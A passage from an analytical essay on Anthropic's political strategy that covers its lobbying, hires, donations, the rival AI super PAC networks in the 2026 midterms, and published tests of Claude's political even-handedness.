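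Anthropic's filings show that it lobbied on procurement and export controls for about a year before either became a crisis, and it lobbied much harder afterwards. Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025) reported that Anthropic was already talking to lawmakers about export controls, national security and procurement standards in early 2025. In the third quarter it lobbied on Trump's AI action plan and his executive orders, including the one against "woke AI", according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Its topics in the first quarter of 2026 included supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the subjects of the Pentagon dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 the company's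 lobbyists were also meeting officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury.

*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, but this did not give Anthropic more influence. In the second quarter of 2025, Nvidia cut its lobbying spending to $620,000 while, in Axios' judgement, it was "securing major wins in Washington". Much of Nvidia's access came through its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the law does not capture such access well. Employees have to register as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying over a three-month period. A chief executive who occasionally phones the president normally falls below that threshold, as does a director who has dinner with a cabinet member. Lobbying reports also omit which officials the lobbyists met and what the lobbyists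 asked for.

The federal figures also leave out state lobbying. Munis (2026) reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that Anthropic and OpenAI backed opposing bills in Illinois in spring 2026. OpenAI's preferred bill would have shielded developers from liability for some extreme disasters, while Anthropic's would have required them to publish safety plans. Adding up state lobbying spending requires searching 50 state databases, many of which don't list amounts. ICCR, a coalition of shareholders, cited an analysis of one company's filings in which 25 of 48 states did not disclose the amounts.

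Even the federal totals vary with the method of counting. Anthropic reported $1.01 million in lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2025, while the Washington Examiner put the figure at $1.18 million. The Examiner apparently added some of the fees of Anthropic's outside firms, which Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying filings, listed separately. A company's own report is supposed to include those fees already, so the higher figure probably counts them twice.

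The same problem makes the latest figures hard to compare with the table. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% on the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the table's figures add up to $4.4 million. If spending on the table's narrower count also rose by 23%, the three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

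### When a connection expires or backfires

Political hires lose value when their contacts leave office, as happened to the lobbyists whose former senators left Congress. Anthropic's former Biden officials were in that position in 2025. Any help Ballard Partners could offer through Wiles became less useful once she left her White House post. The Democrats' takeover of Congress in January 2027 will make some of Anthropic's staff more valuable. Rachel Appleton, its first in-house lobbyist, was once a Democratic counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and her old colleagues will soon be in the majority.

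A company can prepare for such changes by employing people from both parties, but then each party can object to the other's people. Sacks accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". The Daily Beast welcomed the same people as evidence that Democrats now had "their own AI company", a description likely to confirm Republicans' suspicions. A Fox News article described the staff's past in detail, including social media posts that Chris Nulty, Anthropic's head of external communications, had shared after the Capitol riot of January 2021. The article also named the company's Republicans, but after a much longer account of its Democrats.

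It is less clear that these hires caused the government's hostility. Anthropic was refusing terms the Pentagon wanted, and it had opposed the administration on state AI laws. Officials angry about either could have criticized the Biden hires without caring much about them. OpenAI's experience with Lehane suggests that an administration will overlook a Democrat in a senior job when it is otherwise pleased with the company. If so, replacing Anthropic's Democrats with Republicans would have removed one criticism but not the main disagreements. It could also have offended the Democrats who were about to win Congress.

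Anthropic's latest plan is to build ties with potential presidents before the 2028 election. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*, reported that the company advertised in October 2026 for someone to run a "presidential engagement" programme. The new hire will identify likely candidates in both parties, offer them and their advisers education on AI policy "on equal terms", and prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them. The work will continue through the party conventions and the transition to a new president. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, described it as the start of "developing relationships with whomever will be in the White House in 2029".

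This is a relational strategy in Hillman and Hitt's sense, and it answers the criticism that Anthropic approaches officials too late. It can do little about the current administration, which has two more years in office. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a non-partisan group, told Forlini he had not seen a company set up such formal engagement with presidential candidates. He thought its purpose was "shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight". Since Anthropic publicly asks for regulation, shaping it is the more plausible aim. The same team will run the company's political funding, so a candidate who accepts a briefing from Anthropic may reasonably wonder whether a donation depends on how the meeting goes.

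## Donations and election spending

Companies and their executives can give political money in several legal forms, with different rules on size and disclosure. Depending on the form, a donor can hope for goodwill from a president, friendlier legislators, or politicians who are afraid to oppose the industry.

| Where the money goes | Limit on a gift | Are donors public? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
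| A presidential inauguration fund | None | Yes | Google and Meta, $1 million each |
| The White House ballroom | None | Only if the White House names them | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| A president's super PAC | None | Yes | Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million to MAGA Inc. |
| An industry super PAC | None | Yes | Leading the Future |
| A 501(c)(4) nonprofit | None | Not necessarily | Anthropic, $40 million to Public First Action |
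| An employee-funded PAC | $5,000 a year per employee | Yes | AnthroPAC |

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do some election work as long as this is not its main activity. An employee-funded PAC is the only one of the six that can give money directly to a candidate's campaign.

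### Gifts to the president

Donations to an inaugural fund can only buy goodwill, since the election is already over. Sam Altman gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's 2025 fund. In October 2025 the White House named Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the donors to Trump's new ballroom but did not say how much each had given. Google's contribution included $22 million that YouTube paid to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspended account.

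Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna personally gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, in 2025. Trump can't run for a third term, so the money can help only his allies and his standing in the party. Anthropic gave nothing to Trump, as Dario Amodei pointed out during the Pentagon dispute.

People connected with Anthropic gave heavily to Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* added up donations by the company's chief executive, directors and investors over recent election cycles. Amodei gave about $214,000, roughly 0.1% of the total. Most of the money came from wealthy backers such as Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, who gave $38 million to a single super PAC supporting Kamala Harris. A former Trump official cited the donations to argue that Anthropic was more hostile to Trump than its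 rivals were, and called for "very serious scrutiny" of any company that does national security work while "propping up Biden-era policies".

These donations gave Anthropic's opponents an argument, but they did not determine the company's standing with the Trump administration. The administration approved Anthropic as a federal AI vendor in August 2025, along with OpenAI and Google. Altman had given $200,000 to Joe Biden's 2024 campaign and had once compared Trump to Hitler, but OpenAI's relations with the White House improved after he praised Trump in public.

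### Two rival networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. It favors light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. The Brockmans are also among the largest donors. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

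By April 2026 the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal Election Commission filings showed about $75 million for the main super PAC by the end of June. Affiliates such as the nonprofit Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors, may hold part of the difference. The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

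Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded the rival network in November 2025. Its central organisation, the nonprofit Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without an adequate federal replacement. It has three allied super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of the group's total arrived in the last ten days of June.

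Meta set up its own political committees, which focus on state races, and had committed about $65 million to them by February 2026. State legislatures pass most of the AI laws that Meta would have to follow, and state races cost far less than congressional ones.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Without that support, he told Rogelberg, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily" (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic's legislative work led to the creation of a well-funded opponent before the company itself put any money into politics.

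### What Anthropic's money could pay for

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Many news outlets assumed the money would pay for campaign ads. Two months later, *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that Anthropic had restricted the gift to public education and policy work. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars federal contractors from making political contributions. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift and openly stated that it carried the same restriction.

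Transformer's article said Public First might be "a paper tiger" because politicians may have believed it had election money it did not have. The misunderstanding probably helped the group look able to compete with Leading the Future, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected it. Anthropic asks officials to trust its statements about risk, so staying silent on this for two months was a poor choice.

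The restriction also limits the money less than it seems to. Anthropic's gift can pay for educational work that other donors would otherwise have funded, which frees their money for elections. It also raises the limit on the nonprofit's campaign spending. On the usual reading of the tax rules, political activity must stay below half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending, so spending $20 million on education lets the nonprofit spend almost $20 million from other sources on elections. An "educational" ad can also look very much like a campaign ad. One such ad told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

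The contractor ban applies to companies, so individuals at Anthropic can still donate. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, and the FEC published the donation in mid-July. Five other employees together gave more than $2 million, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The super PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported. Jobs and Democracy, which also got nearly $10 million from Public First Action, spent heavily on one House primary in New York. Amodei's money therefore very likely went into that race, although Anthropic's could not. Brockman also gave as an individual, so the ban did not apply to him.

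AnthroPAC, which Anthropic registered on 3 April, is much smaller. Employees fund it voluntarily, and it gives to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It would take 5,000 employees giving the legal maximum to match what Andreessen alone gave Leading the Future. But unlike a super PAC, it can hand a cheque to a legislator at a fundraiser, so it may be better at building relationships than its size suggests.

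### The Alex Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He then ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future began attacking him in November 2025 and had spent more than $1 million by mid-February, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Three quarters of his campaign donations came from outside the state, many from wealthy AI safety advocates. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, was at first the only donor to a new PAC supporting him.

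Both networks kept raising their spending, although neither could show that it worked. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that each network shared a poll in March, with Bores ahead in Public First's but not in Leading the Future's. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him by the vote on 23 June. Rogelberg estimates that all pro-safety super PACs together spent $19 million to support him, while Stan attributes about $15 million to Public First alone. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks together, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million.

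Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores finished second. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, so voters still chose a supporter of AI regulation.

Bores lost after Leading the Future targeted him, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, disputes that the ads caused his defeat. Calvin told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. He added that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. But Bores also had heavy spending in his favour, and candidates who start in single digits often gain simply by becoming known. Lasher had been the favourite from the start,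 and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. One race with this many large donors can't show what effect any of them had.

### The primaries and the midterms

The two networks chose different kinds of races early in the year. After the March primaries, Irwin observed in *What the first AI elections tell us* that Leading the Future was backing near-certain winners and claiming them as its own, while Public First spent where its money might change the result. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who won his nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Public First spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who led by just over 1,000 votes after the primary. Three of Public First's Texas candidates went to runoffs, according to Axios'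 *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

A win rate is weak evidence of influence when the candidates would have won anyway. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, makes this point about Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing sides.

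The AI and crypto industries had an early warning in Illinois, where they spent nearly $20 million on the Democratic primaries in March and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future could have spent more, as it still had $34 million that month.

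AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom Leading the Future or Public First supported in the closest races also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although the Republicans it supported had also done badly.

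Republicans did badly in general that year, so these losses don't show that AI money hurt the candidates who received it. Voters did reject data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that this opposition helped shape key races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, with $74.7 million on the losing sides. That figure circulated after the election, but it makes the AI industry's record look worse than the evidence allows, because most of it was crypto money, including $64 million spent in a single Senate race in Ohio.

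Public First backed at least one winner in a close race. Its first ads supported two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts, and Ricketts held his Nebraska seat in November. But Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so it is hard to credit the win to Public First alone.

Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, presumably judging it by votes. Kovacevich argues that such spending is also meant to send "a signal to other politicians", who learn that one network will attack them for pushing regulation and the other will defend them. Leading the Future did poorly by this measure too. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia won his Republican primary for the Utah state senate after openly attacking AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he said after his win that he would keep working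 on AI policy. Politicians whom the spending scared into silence would be harder to find, though, because they have no reason to say so.

### Leicht's objection to a single bet

Anton Leicht's *The Flood*, written in the summer of 2026, contains the most detailed criticism of how safety advocates spent their money, though Leicht shares their concern. He expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when their firms went public and to put some of the money into politics. He warned that they would find only a few organisations able to use it, nearly all following the same plan. He wrote that the safety movement is "overcommitted to this one bet because it lacks genuine breadth."

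The bet he describes is a policy strategy with two parts. Safety groups try to defeat weaker federal deals now because they expect public concern and state laws to give them a better one later. They also belong to a very broad alliance against overriding state laws, which includes labour unions, child safety groups and populists of the left and right. Few of these allies would accept a federal law that strengthened the oversight of advanced models but cancelled state laws they care about.

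Leicht's example is a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the most ambitious state safety rules into federal law and given more money to the government's AI testing centre. In return, companies would have escaped many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with ties to Public First, ran ads against Trahan that linked her bill to school shootings and did not mention its safety provisions. Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he doubts it would have passed anyway. He worries that the next legislator who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the movement on other issues will expect the same treatment and stay away.

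He also thinks concentrated money is self-defeating. When a few recognisable groups control it, opponents know whom to attack, and each large donation prompts another on the opposing side. He believes a campaign can often be stopped "with a fraction of the funds" spent on it. The Bores race fits this description. By late June pro-safety super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, and $19 million of it had gone to one candidate.

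Leicht reports two replies from the people who chose this strategy. First, they say they had to defend Bores, because otherwise Leading the Future would have gained Fairshake's reputation for ending the careers of politicians its donors dislike. Second, they defend the broad alliance by arguing that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and that no Democrat can win against labour, child safety groups and public opinion at once. They conclude that donors who want results should support one strong effort instead of several weak ones.

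There is a good case for defending Bores, even though he lost. If nobody had come to his aid, an attack costing a few million dollars might have persuaded legislators across the country not to regulate AI. That justifies some of the spending but not necessarily $19 million. Bores was already well known as a target, and the last several million dollars probably did little to reassure other politicians. Leicht makes a similar distinction between getting politicians to care about an issue and getting them elected. He argues that the former is cheap and should come first in every political camp.

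The November results support the operatives' view of the alliance more than Leicht's. Democrats won Congress, and voters proved hostile to the industry, so waiting for a better deal looks more reasonable than it did in June. Any law will still need Republican support, because Trump can veto a bill and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A coalition that has run harsh ads against a compromise may struggle to reach one. But if many safety PACs support different policies, as Leicht proposes, a legislator can take money from one and ignore the rest, and the movement would find it harder to reward anyone for a difficult vote.

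His criticism also applies less well to the choice of parties. Public First Action ran early ads for Blackburn and Ricketts, and in July it announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). It also ran ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Leading the Future had pledged $5 million to support him, and each network approved of something in his record.

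### Friends in Congress and enemies in the White House

Donations to candidates who favour regulation can build relationships with those candidates, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors at least reach more senior people. Anthropic has to weigh this benefit against the offence the donations may give to an administration that wants fewer AI laws. Public First's early support for Blackburn shows the trade-off. She had helped defeat the attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, so supporting her won the group a friend in the president's party but also rewarded her for resisting a policy the White House wanted.

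There is little evidence that the donations caused the administration's hostility. David Sacks had attacked Anthropic four months before the first gift, and reports of the Pentagon dispute also came before it, although the supply chain risk designation followed only 15 days after the announcement. Officials who already distrusted the company may have seen the donations as confirming their suspicions, and press reports that wrongly described the money as campaign funding probably added to the distrust. Anthropic therefore took on much of the political risk of funding a super PAC, even though it could not fund one.

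Leading the Future's donors took less risk with the White House because they and the White House wanted much the same thing from Congress. The Brockmans could give to both MAGA Inc. and the industry's super PAC without contradicting themselves. Anthropic could not have made up for its support of state laws with a large gift to Trump, at least not without appearing insincere to both sides. It could have cultivated Republicans less visibly, as Build American AI did by hosting a reception for Republican senators' chiefs of staff at the party's winter retreat. The reception probably cost very little compared with spending on a Manhattan primary.

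## Ideology: making the case for AI safety to conservatives

Ideological engagement means learning what a political camp values and making one's case in those terms. Hiring and donations can get a company into an official's office, but they don't determine what it says there. A lobbyist can present the same law on testing dangerous models to a progressive as consumer protection, and to a conservative as national security or a check on Silicon Valley's power. This kind of engagement costs little money, but it takes people who understand the camp, and it fails if listeners think the speaker is pretending.

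### How Anthropic came to look partisan

In a post before the 2024 election, Dario Amodei called Trump a "feudal warlord", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*. In June 2025 he wrote in an op-ed that the plan to block state AI laws was "too blunt". Anthropic was then the only major AI lab to back SB 53, a California AI transparency law, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also reportedly stopped using law firms that had settled with Trump under threat of punishment. Vivia Chen, who writes about the legal profession, names nine firms that settled, including Paul Weiss, Skadden and Latham & Watkins.

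The post is the clearest sign of personal hostility. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is much weaker evidence of partisanship, because nearly every Republican senator took the same side when the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporting SB 53 did align the company with a Democratic legislature against the White House. The choice of law firms looks like a judgement on Trump's conduct, but a company that might have to sue the government also has a practical reason to avoid lawyers who have made a deal with it.

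### Sacks's charges and Amodei's reply

The open quarrel began in early October 2025, when Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and then its head of policy, published a talk as an essay. He described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and argued that companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's fears. On 14 October, David Sacks responded on X with his charge of regulatory capture. He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

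Six days later Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Sacks replied, in remarks quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". Hoffman's support probably hurt Anthropic with conservatives, since it let Sacks present a policy dispute as a partisan one. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company.

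The charge of regulatory capture is weak when it comes to startups. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, so it does not apply to startups. Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. The law could still favour Anthropic over rivals its size, because a company that already publishes such documents has less new work to do. 404 Media pointed out that many critics of the industry share Sacks's suspicion of frightening talk about AI, which makes the companies seem more powerful. It found the argument less convincing from Sacks, who had investments in the industry and worked for the president.

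"Woke AI" could refer to regulation or to the answers that models give. The label was wrong for SB 53, because the law is about safety protocols, not political content. Researchers can test whether it fits Claude's answers.

Amodei (2025) answered both charges on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed the company's work for the government, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. He described the moratorium as "a single proposed amendment" with which Anthropic respectfully disagreed, and said the company supported a state law only because Congress was too slow. He denied any wish to harm startups, which he said were among Anthropic's most important customers. He argued that selling advanced chips to China was the greater danger to American leadership, and named two Republican senators who agreed,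 Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. He also said the claim that Anthropic's models were uniquely politically biased was "directly contradicted by the data".

This was ideological engagement, even though Amodei said AI should be a matter of "policy over politics". He opened and closed with praise for remarks by Vice President JD Vance, and he argued mostly from American strength and competition with the Chinese Communist Party. But he did so a week after a public attack, so readers could easily take it for damage control. He did not mention the "feudal warlord" post or the law firms. He accurately called the moratorium a single amendment, but this understated the disagreement, because overriding state laws was one of the main things the White House wanted from Congress on AI.

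### What tests of political bias have found

The charge of wokeness also threatened Anthropic's business. In July 2025, Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*). But researchers have no agreed definition of political bias. Some check whether a model helps both sides equally well, and others ask the model for its opinions.

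Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the company's test of whether a model helps both political sides equally. Testers give the model two requests on the same contested topic, one from each side. Another model then judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics.

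| Published | Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
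| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading in November 2025, an apparent conflict of interest, but when GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers for even-handedness, its grades matched Claude's 92% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The more serious problem is that Claude was tested with standing instructions to be politically neutral and GPT-5 was tested without any. Anthropic acknowledged that such instructions can appreciably change the results, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the setup, although Gemini also ran without them and came first.

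The April 2026 scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The 99% figure, from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), is harder to judge. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an audit from a site run by AI models, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind it on Anthropic's pages. The site ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and two graders from outside Anthropic judged each model even-handed on between 34 and 36 of them. That is a good result, but the test is too small to confirm the 99%, because a model that was even-handed on only 95% of pairs would still pass at least 35 of 36 nearly half the time.

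Claude looks less neutral in tests that ask models for opinions or verdicts, but so do its rivals. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on 20 role-play scenarios, from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Claude scored 24.8, Gemini 28.4 and GPT 29.1. Grok scored −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, publicised a study in which the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) asked five chatbots, including Claude, to rate 26 think tanks. The chatbots gave centre-left institutions an average of 3.4 out of 5 for objectivity and right-leaning ones 1.8. AEI was one of the right-leaning institutions, so it had a stake in the result. The gap also shows bias only if the two groups were equally objective.

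Amodei made the narrower claim that Claude was no worse than other models, and that claim holds up better. He cited two sources. The first was Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report from the conservative Manhattan Institute. Rozado combined several methods because political quizzes have biases of their own and force a model to pick from fixed answers. Amodei said the report found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less biased than most of the main alternatives. His second source was a Stanford study of how users perceive bias. Harrison (2025) reported that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in several popular models, and that a small change to the instructions made many models more neutral. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes a third study, in which the software company Promptfoo tested models on 2,500 political statements and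 placed them all left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

The political scientist Valerie Wirtschafter put more than 80 questions from two political quizzes to several models. In Defense One's *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise*, she reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the most neutral because it regularly refused to give an opinion, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had answered readily. A model that scores well on such a quiz by declining to answer can still favour one side when it summarises an issue or rates a source, which is where AEI found a gap.

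Claude does not stand out in more recent tests either. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a Swedish study from October 2026 of about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 issues. Claude was among the five that usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, although that middle might look left-wing to an American conservative. The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026. According to the text reprinted in Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, ChatGPT's underlying model answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases and that even Grok leaned left more often than not.

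Another test found Grok far to the right. The research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Users also seldom ask such questions. Anthropic found requests for voting advice in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Most of these tests also start with no chat history, and a chatbot that remembers its user may answer differently. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) studied 160 ChatGPT users and found that answers moved slightly towards the user's party when memory was switched on.

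The evidence therefore supports the complaint that Claude leans somewhat left when it expresses views, but not that it is worse than its main competitors. Better scores have not persuaded the administration. On 1 December 2026 Vance said that the makers of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were extremely secular and extremely progressive. His one example was Claude, which he said had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Musk was the one developer "who's been caught doing it". Wirtschafter had also observed that Grok's answers shifted towards Musk's own beliefs.

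Even a perfect score would not resolve a complaint about who gets to instil values in a model. The conservative Washington Free Beacon took up that question in October in *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026), a profile of the ethicists behind Claude's constitution, the 84-page document that Anthropic uses to shape the model's character. A religious conservative could accept that Claude treats Republicans and Democrats equally and still object to a few secular philosophers deciding what counts as good character.

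### The AI safety movement's argument about politics

Anthropic has close ties to a wider movement to prevent AI disasters. Many people in the movement are effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some effective altruists think their community was wrong to treat silence about party politics as a virtue. Newcomers notice that respected members never discuss politicians and conclude that politics doesn't matter. Researchers can't get funding for political analysis, partly because many donors can or will support only non-partisan charities. People who stay out of campaigns also miss a common route to jobs in the next administration.

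These critics want the movement to include open Republicans and open Democrats, as successful industry lobbies do, so that politicians meet people who share their other commitments. They do not want everyone in it to become partisan. The main difficulty is that the movement has very few conservatives.

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Richard Ngo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the AI safety movement needs to change how it thinks. He divides its history into three periods. Its members first developed ideas, then built organisations, and now affect national politics. In the second period they could gamble on a few big successes, because a failed startup does little damage. A bad law can do a great deal of damage, so people in the third period have to make sure their influence is good as well as large.

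Ngo uses environmentalism as a warning, blaming it for blocking nuclear power and other clean energy. By analogy, AI safety advocates might hold back useful research by restricting open models, or make a takeover easier by concentrating control of AI. He told his audience to discount his claims by about a fifth. The claim that environmentalists "caused climate change" needs a larger discount, but his general point doesn't depend on it. He was asking for a better understanding of the forces that shape politics, which is different from hiring more lobbyists. He also argued that political allies judge character, so advocates need to do "the right things for the right reasons".

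AE Studio, a software company that also researches alignment (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), had already tried to reach conservatives. Its *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) reports a survey in which fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers surveyed identified as conservative. Over several months before and around Trump's 2024 victory, AE Studio's staff met Republican congressional aides, representatives from the House's AI task force and think tank researchers. They began with technical basics, such as how little developers understand about how their models work internally, then discussed security failures at AI labs and Chinese theft of intellectual property. They held back specific proposals until their listeners understood how much AI might change the world.

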